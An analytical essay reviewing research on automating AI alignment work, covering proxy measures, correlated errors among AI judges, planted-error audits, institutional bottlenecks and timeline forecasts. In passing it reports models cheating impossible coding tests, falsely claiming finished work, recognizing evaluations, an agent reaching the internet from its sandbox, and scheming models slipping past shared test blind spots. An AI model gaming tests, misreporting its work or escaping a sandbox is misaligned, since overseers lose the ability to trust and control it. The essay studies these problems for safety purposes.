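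The first premise is that a lab can measure alignment only through proxies. The direct test would be to give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see what it does. Labs instead use honesty tests, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and probes of a model's internal activity. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, compares these proxies to testing a drug in a petri dish, which avoids the risk of killing patients but may not predict how the drug would affect them. A company that wants more capable AI can move gradually from benchmarks to real profits, taking somewhat more financial and legal risk at each step, but Griffin worries that alignment has no such intermediate steps.

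The second premise is that drawing a conclusion from proxies requires judgements that are hard to supervise. Someone has to decide how much an experiment on a small misbehaving model reveals about a large one, and how to combine it with other evidence. Experts can be wrong about such matters for decades. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 changed their minds. Physicists corrected this mistake because they could keep testing the idea, but a lab that wrongly clears a dangerous model may not get another chance.

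If people's judgement is systematically flawed, agents that learn from it will make the same mistakes, and the people will not notice. The assessment can then be wrong either because a study draws the wrong conclusion from its proxy, or because the lab combines the studies as if their uncertainties were unrelated, even if every study is right within its stated uncertainty.

Because each model helps to assess the next, the risk also grows with each generation. If every assessment independently had a 5% chance of clearing a scheming model, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be about 40%.

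The premise about proxies is the easiest to dispute, because labs get some direct feedback from failures in real use, such as when an OpenAI agent reached the internet from its sandbox. But such incidents reveal only the misbehaviour that a model fails to hide, so they provide little evidence about scheming.

### Why errors by AI may be harder to catch

People make many research errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI errors may be harder to find. One is optimization pressure. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so it removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the ones they miss.

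Suppose agents' reports contain 100 obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. Reviewers find 110 mistakes and let 90 through. Training then eliminates 80 of the obvious mistakes and none of the subtle ones. Reviewers now find 38 mistakes, about a third as many as before, and will probably conclude that the agents have become much more reliable, even though 82 mistakes still get through.

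Agents also make mistakes that people would not. For example, when an agent writes a test, the model being tested might recognize it as a test because an AI wrote it, since language models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from subtle clues. A human reviewer would not think to check for that.

The third reason is that agents built from the same model share weights and training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes, whereas human researchers have at least had different teachers. The fourth is volume. When an assessment is based on thousands of AI-written studies, there are more hidden connections between the studies, and reviewers have less time for each one. At the company He and colleagues studied, people either approved most of the extra code without comment or did not review it at all.

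Finally, the safety of a very capable model may depend on arguments that people cannot follow, perhaps because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts. This is the most speculative of the five reasons and matters least for the agents labs use now.

The damage could spread further once agents invent their own measures of alignment. If a measure has a hidden flaw, that flaw affects every study aimed at improving the score.

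These are reasons to expect a problem, but they don't show how large it is. Human researchers also write to please reviewers, so AI models differ from them only in how strongly they are optimized to do so. Current models do make serious errors. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished. But Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

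### When studies share their mistakes

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a model is not scheming. Together the papers look convincing, but all ten might rely on the same theory of how language models acquire a personality. If that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten could be invalid.

A standard formula from statistics shows how much such overlap matters. Suppose n studies estimate the same quantity, such as how often a model lies under pressure, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Averaging them is then as good as averaging this many independent studies:

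n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 100 studies and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.2), or about 4.8. Other values give:

| Number of studies | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The effective number of studies can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.2, a lab whose agents produce 1,000 studies instead of 100 gains almost nothing. Halving the correlation among the 100 studies would help far more.

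A correlation of 0.2 is plausible. Researchers have measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes, though not when judging whole alignment studies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, which implies an average correlation of about 0.2. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.39 and provided only as much evidence as 2.18 independent ones.

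Correlated errors are another problem. Suppose a lab runs five tests for scheming, and each misses a scheming model 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵). Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the tests share a blind spot, for example because the model can recognize all of them as tests. Then the chance that all five miss a scheming model is at least 5%, however good the tests are otherwise.

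The possible blind spot makes a clean result much weaker evidence that the model isn't scheming. Suppose the lab initially thinks the model has a 20% chance of scheming, and a model that isn't scheming always passes. After five passes, the lab should lower that estimate to 1 in 400,000 if the tests are independent, but only to about 1 in 80 given the possible blind spot.

A sixth test of the same kind would hardly help, even if it missed only 10% of scheming models. A worse test that missed half of them, but for unrelated reasons, would cut the share that every test misses from 5% to 2.5%. A lab should therefore sometimes prefer a weak new method to another good test of a kind it already uses.

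AI judges sometimes share blind spots. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges found a contradiction where there was none.

Neither calculation gives a lab a usable number, because nobody knows the real correlations. The formula also includes only correlations between pairs of studies, but three or more studies can depend on one another even if no two of them are correlated. Correlations can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

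### Carlsmith's comparison with other sciences

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks people can evaluate much of alignment research the way they evaluate other sciences. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he distinguishes fields by how people can judge the work. In some, people can watch a number go up. In sciences such as biology, they also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what it means, but they can test rival interpretations with more experiments. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism and some political debates, neither experiments nor formal proofs help much, and people have to rely on "just thinking about it".

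Carlsmith groups much of alignment research with biology, as empirical work. For example, a team that suspects a model misunderstood a question rather than lied can reword the question and try again. People have a good record of evaluating this kind of work, but a much weaker record of evaluating conceptual research.

He gives three more reasons for optimism. Companies also want AI to do biology and AI research, so they have strong commercial reasons to get better at evaluating research. At first, people only need to evaluate research at the level of top human experts, not research far beyond that. And agents that could do only the experimental part of alignment would still be very useful, because they could run many experiments on evaluation methods. They might test whether a debate between two AI systems helps people judge a difficult claim, or whether good judgement on easy problems carries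 over to harder ones.

I find this persuasive for individual studies, but less so for the final assessment.

Carlsmith accepts that any safety case for the first automated alignment researchers will be partly conceptual, because someone has to turn many kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about that step. They and Carlsmith still disagree about how much conceptual judgement it requires. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it can be done without any major advance that experiments cannot test.

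Research on evaluation methods has also run into problems. Geoffrey Irving, one of the four researchers behind the May argument, described one in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. In experiments at OpenAI, two people debated the answer to a physics problem before a judge who did not know it. One way to win was to make a long, complicated, false argument whose flaw neither debater could find. The honest debater could say only that something seemed wrong, and the other could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out. Irving says researchers have no good solution to this problem, which could also affect debates between AI systems.

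Irving also distrusts the idea that good behaviour on familiar tasks will carry over to new ones. In about 2022, he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions. After the team trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Sparrow was weak by today's standards, and Irving accepts that better models may generalize better, but he doesn't think labs should count on it.

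### Leike's case for optimism

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that researchers have already made much of the field measurable. They can measure weak-to-strong supervision by the share of the performance gap recovered, test the alignment of released models with automated audits, and test methods for controlling untrusted models with automated attacks. In other areas, researchers could write a scoring guide, let agents optimize against it, and revise it until it was hard to game.

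He also thinks the automated researcher he proposed in 2022 is a realistic target. If it were only about as good as human alignment researchers, they could read and understand its work, because it would be in their own field.

His evidence is that models improved quickly in 2025. In automated audits like Petri's, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, behaved much better than the models Anthropic released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, behaved better still. Other tests and users' impressions showed the same improvement. When Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, the model also became less misaligned, so its good scores were probably not just a result of knowing it was being tested.

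This is evidence that labs can correct the failures they see. Even *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal Anthropic document, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned. But Leike says labs are still working "on easy mode", because people can understand what the models do. He also reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although Anthropic's oversight research focused on them for much of 2025.

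A later test of his claim that people could follow a human-level researcher's work was discouraging. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors did not do significantly better than chance at telling deliberately flawed safety research from sound work, and they fully identified the flaw in only 17% of cases. Honest mistakes may be easier to find than hidden flaws, and the best AI models probably did better than the human auditors.

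If agents lack research taste, Leike suggests that they could try many things, people could pick out the most interesting findings, and agents could then replicate those many times. Replication would eliminate results that were due to luck, but not those due to a shared mistake. For example, if ten agents use the same software with an answer-length limit that is too low, they will all reproduce the same false result.

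A commenter on Leike's essay argues that a lab cannot separate the fuzzy parts of an agent's work from the rest and check only those, because an agent writing a program makes dozens of small judgements, such as which results to plot and which patterns to mention.

A lab could also respond by trusting agents' work less. If it treated 100 AI-written studies as equivalent to five good ones, it would lose much of the benefit of automation but avoid false confidence. But to decide how much to trust the work, it would need to know how many mistakes get past its reviewers.

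### Which checks people have tried

The argument suggests five additions to a verification pipeline, beyond the benchmarks and staged release reviews that labs already use:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent replication | Lucky results and coding mistakes | Assumptions that both teams share | Researchers repeat runs and try methods on other models; Leike proposes replicating key findings many times |
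| Different models and methods | Mistakes specific to one model or method | Mistakes common to all of them | Researchers have tried different models as judges; wider use is planned |
| Seeded errors | The share of known kinds of error that reviewers miss | Kinds of error nobody has thought of | Researchers have tried it on papers, proposals and safety experiments |
| Records of assumptions | Results that would fail together | Assumptions nobody has noticed | Proposed |
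| People who combine evidence | Evidence that the lab has counted twice | Biases they all share | Labs do this for releases; tests of how well it works are proposals |

Seeding errors is the most developed of these. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early experiment in which Liu and Shah put one technical error into each of 13 computer science papers, and language models found seven of the errors. By November 2026, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reported that when 100 errors were planted in ten psychology papers, models immediately found nearly all of the simple ones. To make harder errors, the researchers had to delete text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure.

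Most planted errors are also too easy in other projects. *FLAWS* (2025) filtered out invalid and easy errors, which left 39% of the errors written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7% of those written by GPT-5. A lab that skipped this filtering would overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors.

A test that plants errors in papers also needs to count false alarms, since a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every planted error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) deals with this by giving reviewers one clean copy of each paper and three copies with errors. The errors range from subtle to blatant, and each flawed copy contains only about four, so that it resembles a real paper.

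A lab can use the results to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and also find 30 real ones. If real errors are equally hard to find, there were about 50, and about 20 remain. With so few planted errors, though, the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 39% to 78%, so the total could be anywhere from 38 to 77. And if optimization pressure has made the real errors subtler, so that reviewers catch only 30% of them, the total is 100 and 70 remain.

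AI reviewers are improving but remain unreliable on research design. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell a proposed experiment from a nearly identical version with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 5 chose the sound version 77.9% of the time across 1,858 pairs, though an estimated 14% of the pairs were invalid, which may explain part of the shortfall. Models often changed their answer when the order of the two versions changed, and they favoured flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional. An agent trained to score well with such a reviewer would learn to write flawed proposals with those qualities.

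Evidence on whether different models make good cross-checks is mixed. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* found that the errors different models catch are surprisingly uncorrelated, which is a good reason to combine them. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, as do models from the same developer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in their random training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. Using different models therefore helps, but by the earlier formula, ten of them would be worth only about 3.2 independent judges, compared with about 2.3 for ten that differ only in seed.

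Checking a result with different methods may help more, because a theory and an experiment usually go wrong for different reasons. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving and others founded in 2026 to work on aligning superintelligence, plans to automate research in this way. Agents would develop a theory, use it to make predictions and test these in experiments, so a false result would have to pass two kinds of check. Resolution also plans to let a model check its work against a model from another family. It expects its proofs to cover only simplified cases, so even a correct proof would need support from experiments. Resolution's founders are not confident that the plan will work in time.

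The second team should start from the research question, without the first team's code or data, or the replication won't add much. In the deception project, the second team would have to decide for itself what counts as a lie. This takes far more work than a rerun, so a lab could reserve it for the few results that a release depends on.

A record of assumptions would list what has to be true for each result to hold. One entry might be that a model believes whatever it says when nobody pressures it. If someone later disproved this, the lab could find every study that relied on it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing Bayesian belief networks from research on safety cases. These networks give each claim a probability and link it to the claims it depends on. In the five-test example, the possible blind spot would be a single claim linked to all five tests, so researchers could see that they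 shouldn't multiply the tests' miss rates as if they were independent.

Someone still has to build the network and set the probabilities. An early assessment can be as informal as a survey of research staff. A lab could instead assign a few people to combine evidence, and have them practise on forecasting questions whose answers are related and will become known. It could also use the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise. Bowkis and colleagues expect that such improvements to human judgement will help but won't be enough.

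Bowkis and colleagues propose that an agent design a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has taught, so that people could check those few carefully. Asking the agent to pick out the most important existing studies would also leave less to check, but the lab would then depend on the agent's choice. To score the new studies, a second agent would try to predict the conclusions of the original research from them alone. The score would measure how well the new studies preserve the original conclusions, not whether those conclusions are true.

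### Testing for failure early

Several proposals would test whether people can catch agents' mistakes before a lab relies on them to do so. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* suggests giving safety researchers faulty results, or a faulty model, without telling them, and seeing whether they notice. Its author thinks the original design mostly doesn't work but a similar test might. The audits by Shenoy and colleagues are similar, but the auditors knew some of the research might be flawed.

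Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that use finished research. A lab would give agents the notes and code from partway through a project, and compare what they did next with what the human researchers did. The project would have to be more recent than the agents' training data, so that they could not remember the answer. Non-experts could also use agents to try to solve problems that researchers have already solved, under different team structures and review procedures. Because the researchers would already know the right answer, this would be one of the few direct experiments on how a lab should organize such work.

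Another proposal is to test how well reviewers can check a whole body of research. One team would have an agent hide errors across many papers, and another team would look for them with AI assistance. Reviewers who are good at finding a flaw in one paper may still miss a false assumption that all the papers share.

A lab could run a smaller version each time it adopts a new model, seeding the same kinds of error. If reviewers caught a smaller share of the errors, or replications by separate teams disagreed more often, the lab would have a reason to slow the handover. It should set the thresholds in advance, because a team that has come to rely on its agents will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

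Failing these tests would be more informative than passing them. Researchers who miss simple flaws will probably miss complicated ones too, but those who catch every simple flaw may still overlook mistakes that agents have learned to make convincing.

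## The dispute over whether institutions or model capability is the main limit

Two research managers could agree on all the evidence so far and still make opposite plans. One would start rebuilding the lab's review process now, because the next model will arrive before that work is done. The other would wait for the next model and have it do the rebuilding.

### The case that institutions are the limit

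*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, rejects what it calls the "big" version of the plan to automate alignment research. In that version, the productivity of alignment research depends on model capability, so it will grow along with the risks from more advanced AI. Some forecasters infer that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper calls this a critical error. It argues that structural barriers, rather than a lack of intelligence, are the main bottleneck, and that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity.

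An incident at OpenAI, probably the September case in which an agent got online, fits this argument. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) quotes the company's timeline. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run went on for another two and a half hours. A better monitor could have saved at most 15 minutes, and most of the delay came after the review began.

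Better models may also do little for some kinds of preparation. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gives three examples in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025). Improving hardware and physical security can take months or years, as can changing an organization's norms. A safety method that needs a large training run also needs managers to give up computing power when others want it too.

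How much such delays matter depends on how long the critical period is. Suppose agents make a team ten times as productive, but only after six months of adjustment during which it works at its old pace. Over three years, the team does 306 months' worth of work instead of the 360 it would have done without the delay, a loss of 15%. Over nine months, it does 36 instead of 90, a loss of 60%. So anyone who expects a short critical period has more reason to worry about institutions, unless better models shorten the adjustment too.

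In a passage quoted in *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?*, a comment on Hobbhahn's post, Ryan Greenblatt imagines, "quite optimistically", a year with AI that makes work three times faster, followed by a year with AI that makes it ten times faster. Those two years would produce 13 years of work, 11 more than usual. He guesses that safety researchers might lose half of that gain to integration delays, safety precautions and the difficulty of speeding up safety work, leaving about six extra years. That would still be a large gain, so institutional limits can be real without making automation pointless.

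### The case that better models will remove the limit

One objection is that a capable enough model can do most of this adjustment itself. An agent that can run a research project can presumably also write the harness, document the code and review other agents' results. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and one expected "one massive binding constraint, which is human time" to disappear past a certain threshold.

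Labs are already giving AI more of their research work. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development in February 2026 and 26% by August. Here, "led" means that AI completed most of a task from a high-level request while people supervised. They also cite an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. A manager could see that delay as a reason to reorganize the lab's people or to remove them from the process.

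The forecasts of the AI Futures Project show how soon this view could matter. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They used several methods:

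| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in staff's self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match METR's estimate of AI's current effect | February 2027 (median) |

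The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because at least three of the five methods depend on data from Anthropic. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also changed a great deal. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Less than three months later, they brought their dates forward sharply because of METR's report on Anthropic. Even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of the speedup they now infer from the report.

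In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks they overreacted. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times faster with no extra help from AI. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to buy that compute.

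Tadepalli also doubts the uplift that Anthropic's staff have reported, which reached 12x in October. Even a 7x uplift would mean that the company should prefer losing 91% of its experimental compute to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount, which implies a speedup of only about 1.3x. This excludes whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, so the full effect of AI must be larger.

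Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The AI Futures Project's view is close enough to his that a lab should plan for the possibility whichever is right.

Even if the forecast is right, alignment research may not take care of itself. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they call for a pause or a substantial slowdown. Their forecast supports the claim that models will soon be able to do the work, but not that labs can trust a model to judge it. Alignment research is partly supposed to find out whether they can.

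Carlsmith points out that companies have commercial reasons to get better at evaluating research, which is somewhat reassuring. But the solutions they find may come too late for alignment, or may only be good enough for fields where mistakes do less harm.

### Turning vague concerns into precise questions

David Africa accepts that AI will soon do most of the technical work and still expects a shortage of human judgement. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, divides alignment research into four categories:

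| Category | Example | Expected automation, as of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified technical work | Running a set of tests on a new model | Nearly complete within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for flattery | Under way, with slow progress on some problems |
| Formalization | Defining deception precisely enough to test for it | AI roughly doubles people's speed, with no sudden jump within 18 months |
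| Strategic judgement | Deciding whether a research direction is worth pursuing | Probably last |

Formalization here means turning a vague worry into a precise question that researchers can work on, as people did for the deception project. Africa says most of his team's research agendas are stuck at this step, and three of the five explicitly lack the right precise questions. AI can suggest 20 ways to formalize a worry, but in his view it cannot yet identify which one captures the original worry. Two researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues similarly said that it is easy for AI to generate ideas and harder to separate the good ones from the bad.

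If he is right, people who are good at formalization become more valuable as AI speeds up the rest of the work. Suppose a project takes an ordinary researcher 50 hours of technical work and 50 of formalization and judgement. A researcher who does the second part in half the time finishes in 75 hours instead of 100, and so produces 1.33 times as much. If AI makes the technical work ten times faster and formalization and judgement twice as fast, the ordinary researcher needs 30 hours and the better one needs 17.5, so the better one produces 1.71 times as much. Africa therefore recommends that funders stop paying for people to implement experiments, and pay instead for researchers with good taste and the infrastructure to support them.

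His evidence is mostly what researchers have told him and his colleagues, and he calls the quantitative evidence on formalization "thin". He also lists developments that would prove him wrong. Researchers might find ways to quickly generate testable predictions from a formalization, which would make it much easier to check. Taste might also turn out to be ordinary reasoning plus a lot of search, in which case it could improve as suddenly as models' command of language once did.

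His 18 months end in September 2027, and the AI Futures Project, using one of its methods, predicts a superhuman AI researcher by then. Both predictions could come true if models' taste improves in AI research but not in alignment research. A model can run thousands of experiments to learn which ones raise a benchmark score, but it can't use that method to learn which definition of deception matters.

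### If capability research speeds up more

Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automation will speed up capability research much more than alignment research. Capability research has clear scores to aim for, and a model cannot fake the ability to solve a hard problem, but it can fake good behaviour in a test it recognizes. When Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity during testing, it found signs in 29% of transcripts that the model recognized it was being tested, although the model mentioned this in only about 1%. Alignment also has conceptual questions with no real counterpart in capability research, such as what it means for a system to be aligned.

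Alignment research can get much faster and still fall further behind if capability research speeds up more. If AI doubled the speed of capability research and made alignment research 1.5 times faster, each year would bring two years of capability progress at the old pace but only 1.5 years of alignment progress, so alignment would fall another half a year behind.

There may be little time to catch up between models. Lermen cites estimates that the world's AI computing power doubles every 7 months, and that improved methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every 8 months. If both continue, the combined doubling time, T, is given by

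1/T = 1/7 + 1/8

or about 3.7 months. During a six-month reorganization, effective computing power would roughly triple.

Lermen also estimates that 10,000 agents, each producing 1,000 tokens a second, would give people about a trillion tokens a day to oversee, roughly 10,000 times what 1,000 full-time researchers could read. The assumed rate is probably too high. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and they generated 130 billion tokens. That is about 41 tokens a second each. But Anthropic had around 30,000 agents running at any one time in August 2026. At 41 tokens a second each, those agents would still produce about 1,200 times what 1,000 researchers could read.

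Nobody needs to read everything an AI writes, just as a manager doesn't read every note an employee makes. The mathematicians' result came with a proof that a computer could check, so there was little need to read the 130 billion tokens behind it. When an alignment result has no such check, people have to rely on summaries and on whatever wrote them.

Lermen's argument is weakest for failures that have good tests, where Chen and colleagues showed that agents can make fast progress. He acknowledges that some parts of alignment research have benchmarks. The gap he predicts should therefore be small for flattery or prompt injection, and large for deciding whether to trust a new model.

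### Automating safety pipelines now

Hobbhahn argued in April 2025 that labs and outside groups should start automating safety work immediately. He thought models were ready for a good deal of pipeline automation but not yet for research automation. Ideally, a pipeline would improve as soon as a lab plugs in a new model, as a coding tool does.

His example is monitoring, in which one model watches another. Before a new model arrives, the team prepares tests for whether it would collude with the model it watches and whether it deliberately underperforms, as well as procedures for attacking models and building test environments. When the model arrives, the team runs the tests and then uses the model in those procedures to help make the next model safer, under the supervision of a monitor the team already trusts.

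He sketches a $2.5 million budget for a new organization, with $1 million for staff, $1.1 million for computing power for experiments and $400,000 for a final series of runs, each twice as expensive as the one before. The funder would pay for larger runs if safety improved predictably with spending. Otherwise, the organization would close or try something else.

Hobbhahn expects later models to make nearly all of this work obsolete. He wants it anyway, for a head start of a few months or years. Whether that is worth paying for depends on a simple comparison. A tool pays for itself if

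share of working time saved × months in use > months of work to build it

Suppose a team spends two months building a tool that then saves a quarter of the team's time. The tool has to last eight months to save as much time as it took to build. If a new model makes it useless after four, the team has lost a month. But if agents help to build it in two weeks, it makes up that time in two months, and the team is half a month ahead after four. Rapid progress is therefore a reason to wait only if it shortens a tool's useful life by a larger proportion than it shortens the time needed to build it.

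Some maintenance is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks must be selected again for each new model, because tasks get easier as models improve. A team can test a new model with an old pipeline and learn nothing, because the model passes every test.

Commenters on the post raised other objections. One feared that automating experiments without the underlying theory would start self-improvement with no framework that could cope with superintelligence. Another thought that people who want to do this work should first try to join a lab, because outsiders lack computing power and access to the best models. Someone raising money for an outside organization replied that what was missing was infrastructure, which could take more than two years to set up.

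Labs have since automated much of what Hobbhahn described. Pistillo and colleagues, who include Hobbhahn, report that agents now generate test data and environments, and summarize and filter the results. But this automation produces far more than people can use. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, people see fewer than one in a million of all transcripts.

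### Research fleets

An earlier proposal, *Building AI Research Fleets* (Goldhaber and Hoogland, 2025), describes an "institutional overhang", in which AI has become more capable faster than organizations have learned to work around its weaknesses. Goldhaber and Hoogland expect labs to split research among specialized agents, as factories split a craftsman's job among the stations of an assembly line, rather than replace each scientist with an AI scientist. Each researcher would direct a small institution of agents.

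Their first steps are modest. Researchers spend some time each week automating their own work. The organization keeps good documentation because agents do better with context, and it moves its code and notes to a few places where agents can find them. One named person is responsible for automation. Managers tolerate early AI mistakes and use them to improve quality control.

Most of the cost is staff time and the computing power for thousands of attempts, most of which fail. Documentation should remain useful after a model is replaced, because the next model will need the same context. A detailed division of labour among agents is riskier. One commenter objected that the word "fleet" implies a particular design, when much useful automation consists of ordinary scripts and plug-ins. In the April trial at Anthropic, a fixed workflow made agents less effective, which supports that caution.

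The advice to tolerate early mistakes also suits code better than conclusions, because a false conclusion causes no visible failure. Another commenter suggested that people write the specifications and tests and have AI write the main code, which would limit the damage from mistakes wherever someone can write a good test.

Labs have adopted the scale of this proposal more visibly than its quality control. OpenAI's research organization used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in November 2026. Labs have also taken up documentation. Africa reports, second-hand, that Anthropic blamed its remaining obstacles to automation on missing context and tools, and was building shared documents and making videos of Claude's work to help people check it. This doesn't show that agent fleets produce more sound alignment research, because nobody has compared teams with and without them.

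### Reserving compute and staff time

A lab could also set resources aside for safety in advance. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that the government identify the riskiest kinds of automated research and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They look for measures that would be worth having even if the risks turned out small.

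Redwood Research's formula gives a rough estimate of how much a lab's other research would slow down if it moved compute to alignment. Suppose a lab raises alignment's share of its experimental compute from 5% to 25%. Its other research would have 79% as much compute as before and would slow down by about 10%. Alignment research would have five times as much compute and would go about twice as fast if the same formula applied to it, but nobody knows whether it does. Hobbhahn suggests that labs ask which safety method would reliably benefit from $1 billion of compute, and it is not obvious that any would.

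Compute does not become obsolete when a new model arrives, so this proposal carries the least risk of preparing for the wrong model. Its weakness is enforcement, because outsiders have had few ways to check promises like the one OpenAI made to its Superalignment team. Pistillo and colleagues note that METR planned to verify how much compute Anthropic devoted to safety, but the check was dropped partway through the assessment. In a sign of some demand for a slowdown inside the companies, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

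Because staff time is limited, labs have to choose what to postpone. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* suggests writing a detailed plan for a big engineering project now and leaving the work to later agents. A team might complete ten small projects in six months and then the big one in two, instead of spending seven months on the big one alone. Waiting makes sense for a project that nothing else depends on, but not for held-out tests, which a lab needs before it can judge the later agents' work.

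Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than labs would have if AI advances quickly in 2027, or if it has no fallback if progress takes longer. Documentation, held-out tests and reserved compute meet both criteria reasonably well, but an elaborate system built around how one model behaves meets neither.

### Observations that would separate the views

The views predict different results for several things that a lab could measure:

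| What to measure | Result that would favour "better models are enough" | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws that get past every check, after a lab adopts a new model and changes nothing else | The share falls with each model | The share falls only when the lab also changes how it reviews work |
| Sound alignment results from teams with the same model but different procedures | Similar numbers | Large, lasting differences |
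| Research questions chosen by agents and by senior researchers, judged blind by other experts | Experts prefer the agents' questions by September 2027 | Agents supply more options, but people still have to choose (Africa) |
| Speedup of alignment and capability research in the same lab | About equal, including on fuzzy tasks | Capability research pulls ahead, most of all where alignment has no good tests (Lermen) |

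The test with planted flaws is the closest to being ready. Pistillo and colleagues cite two precedents. American airport security projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the inspectors already know. Apollo Research has planted failures in real agent transcripts to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody has published such a test of the people who are meant to catch what the monitors miss. The results would probably overstate performance somewhat, because both people and models behave differently when they suspect a test.

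They also propose measuring how long a lab takes to notice, review and fix a problem. If one incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers kept handling 50 a week, clearing the flags would take almost two years. Reviewers would surely work faster in an emergency, but a lab should find out how much faster before one happens.

A shorter time would be ambiguous, however, because a lab could achieve it by letting AI resolve the flags without human review. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report those cases separately. Better models would have removed a real bottleneck if people and AI together still caught as many planted flaws as before, but if more flaws got through, the time would have fallen only because the lab had stopped checking.
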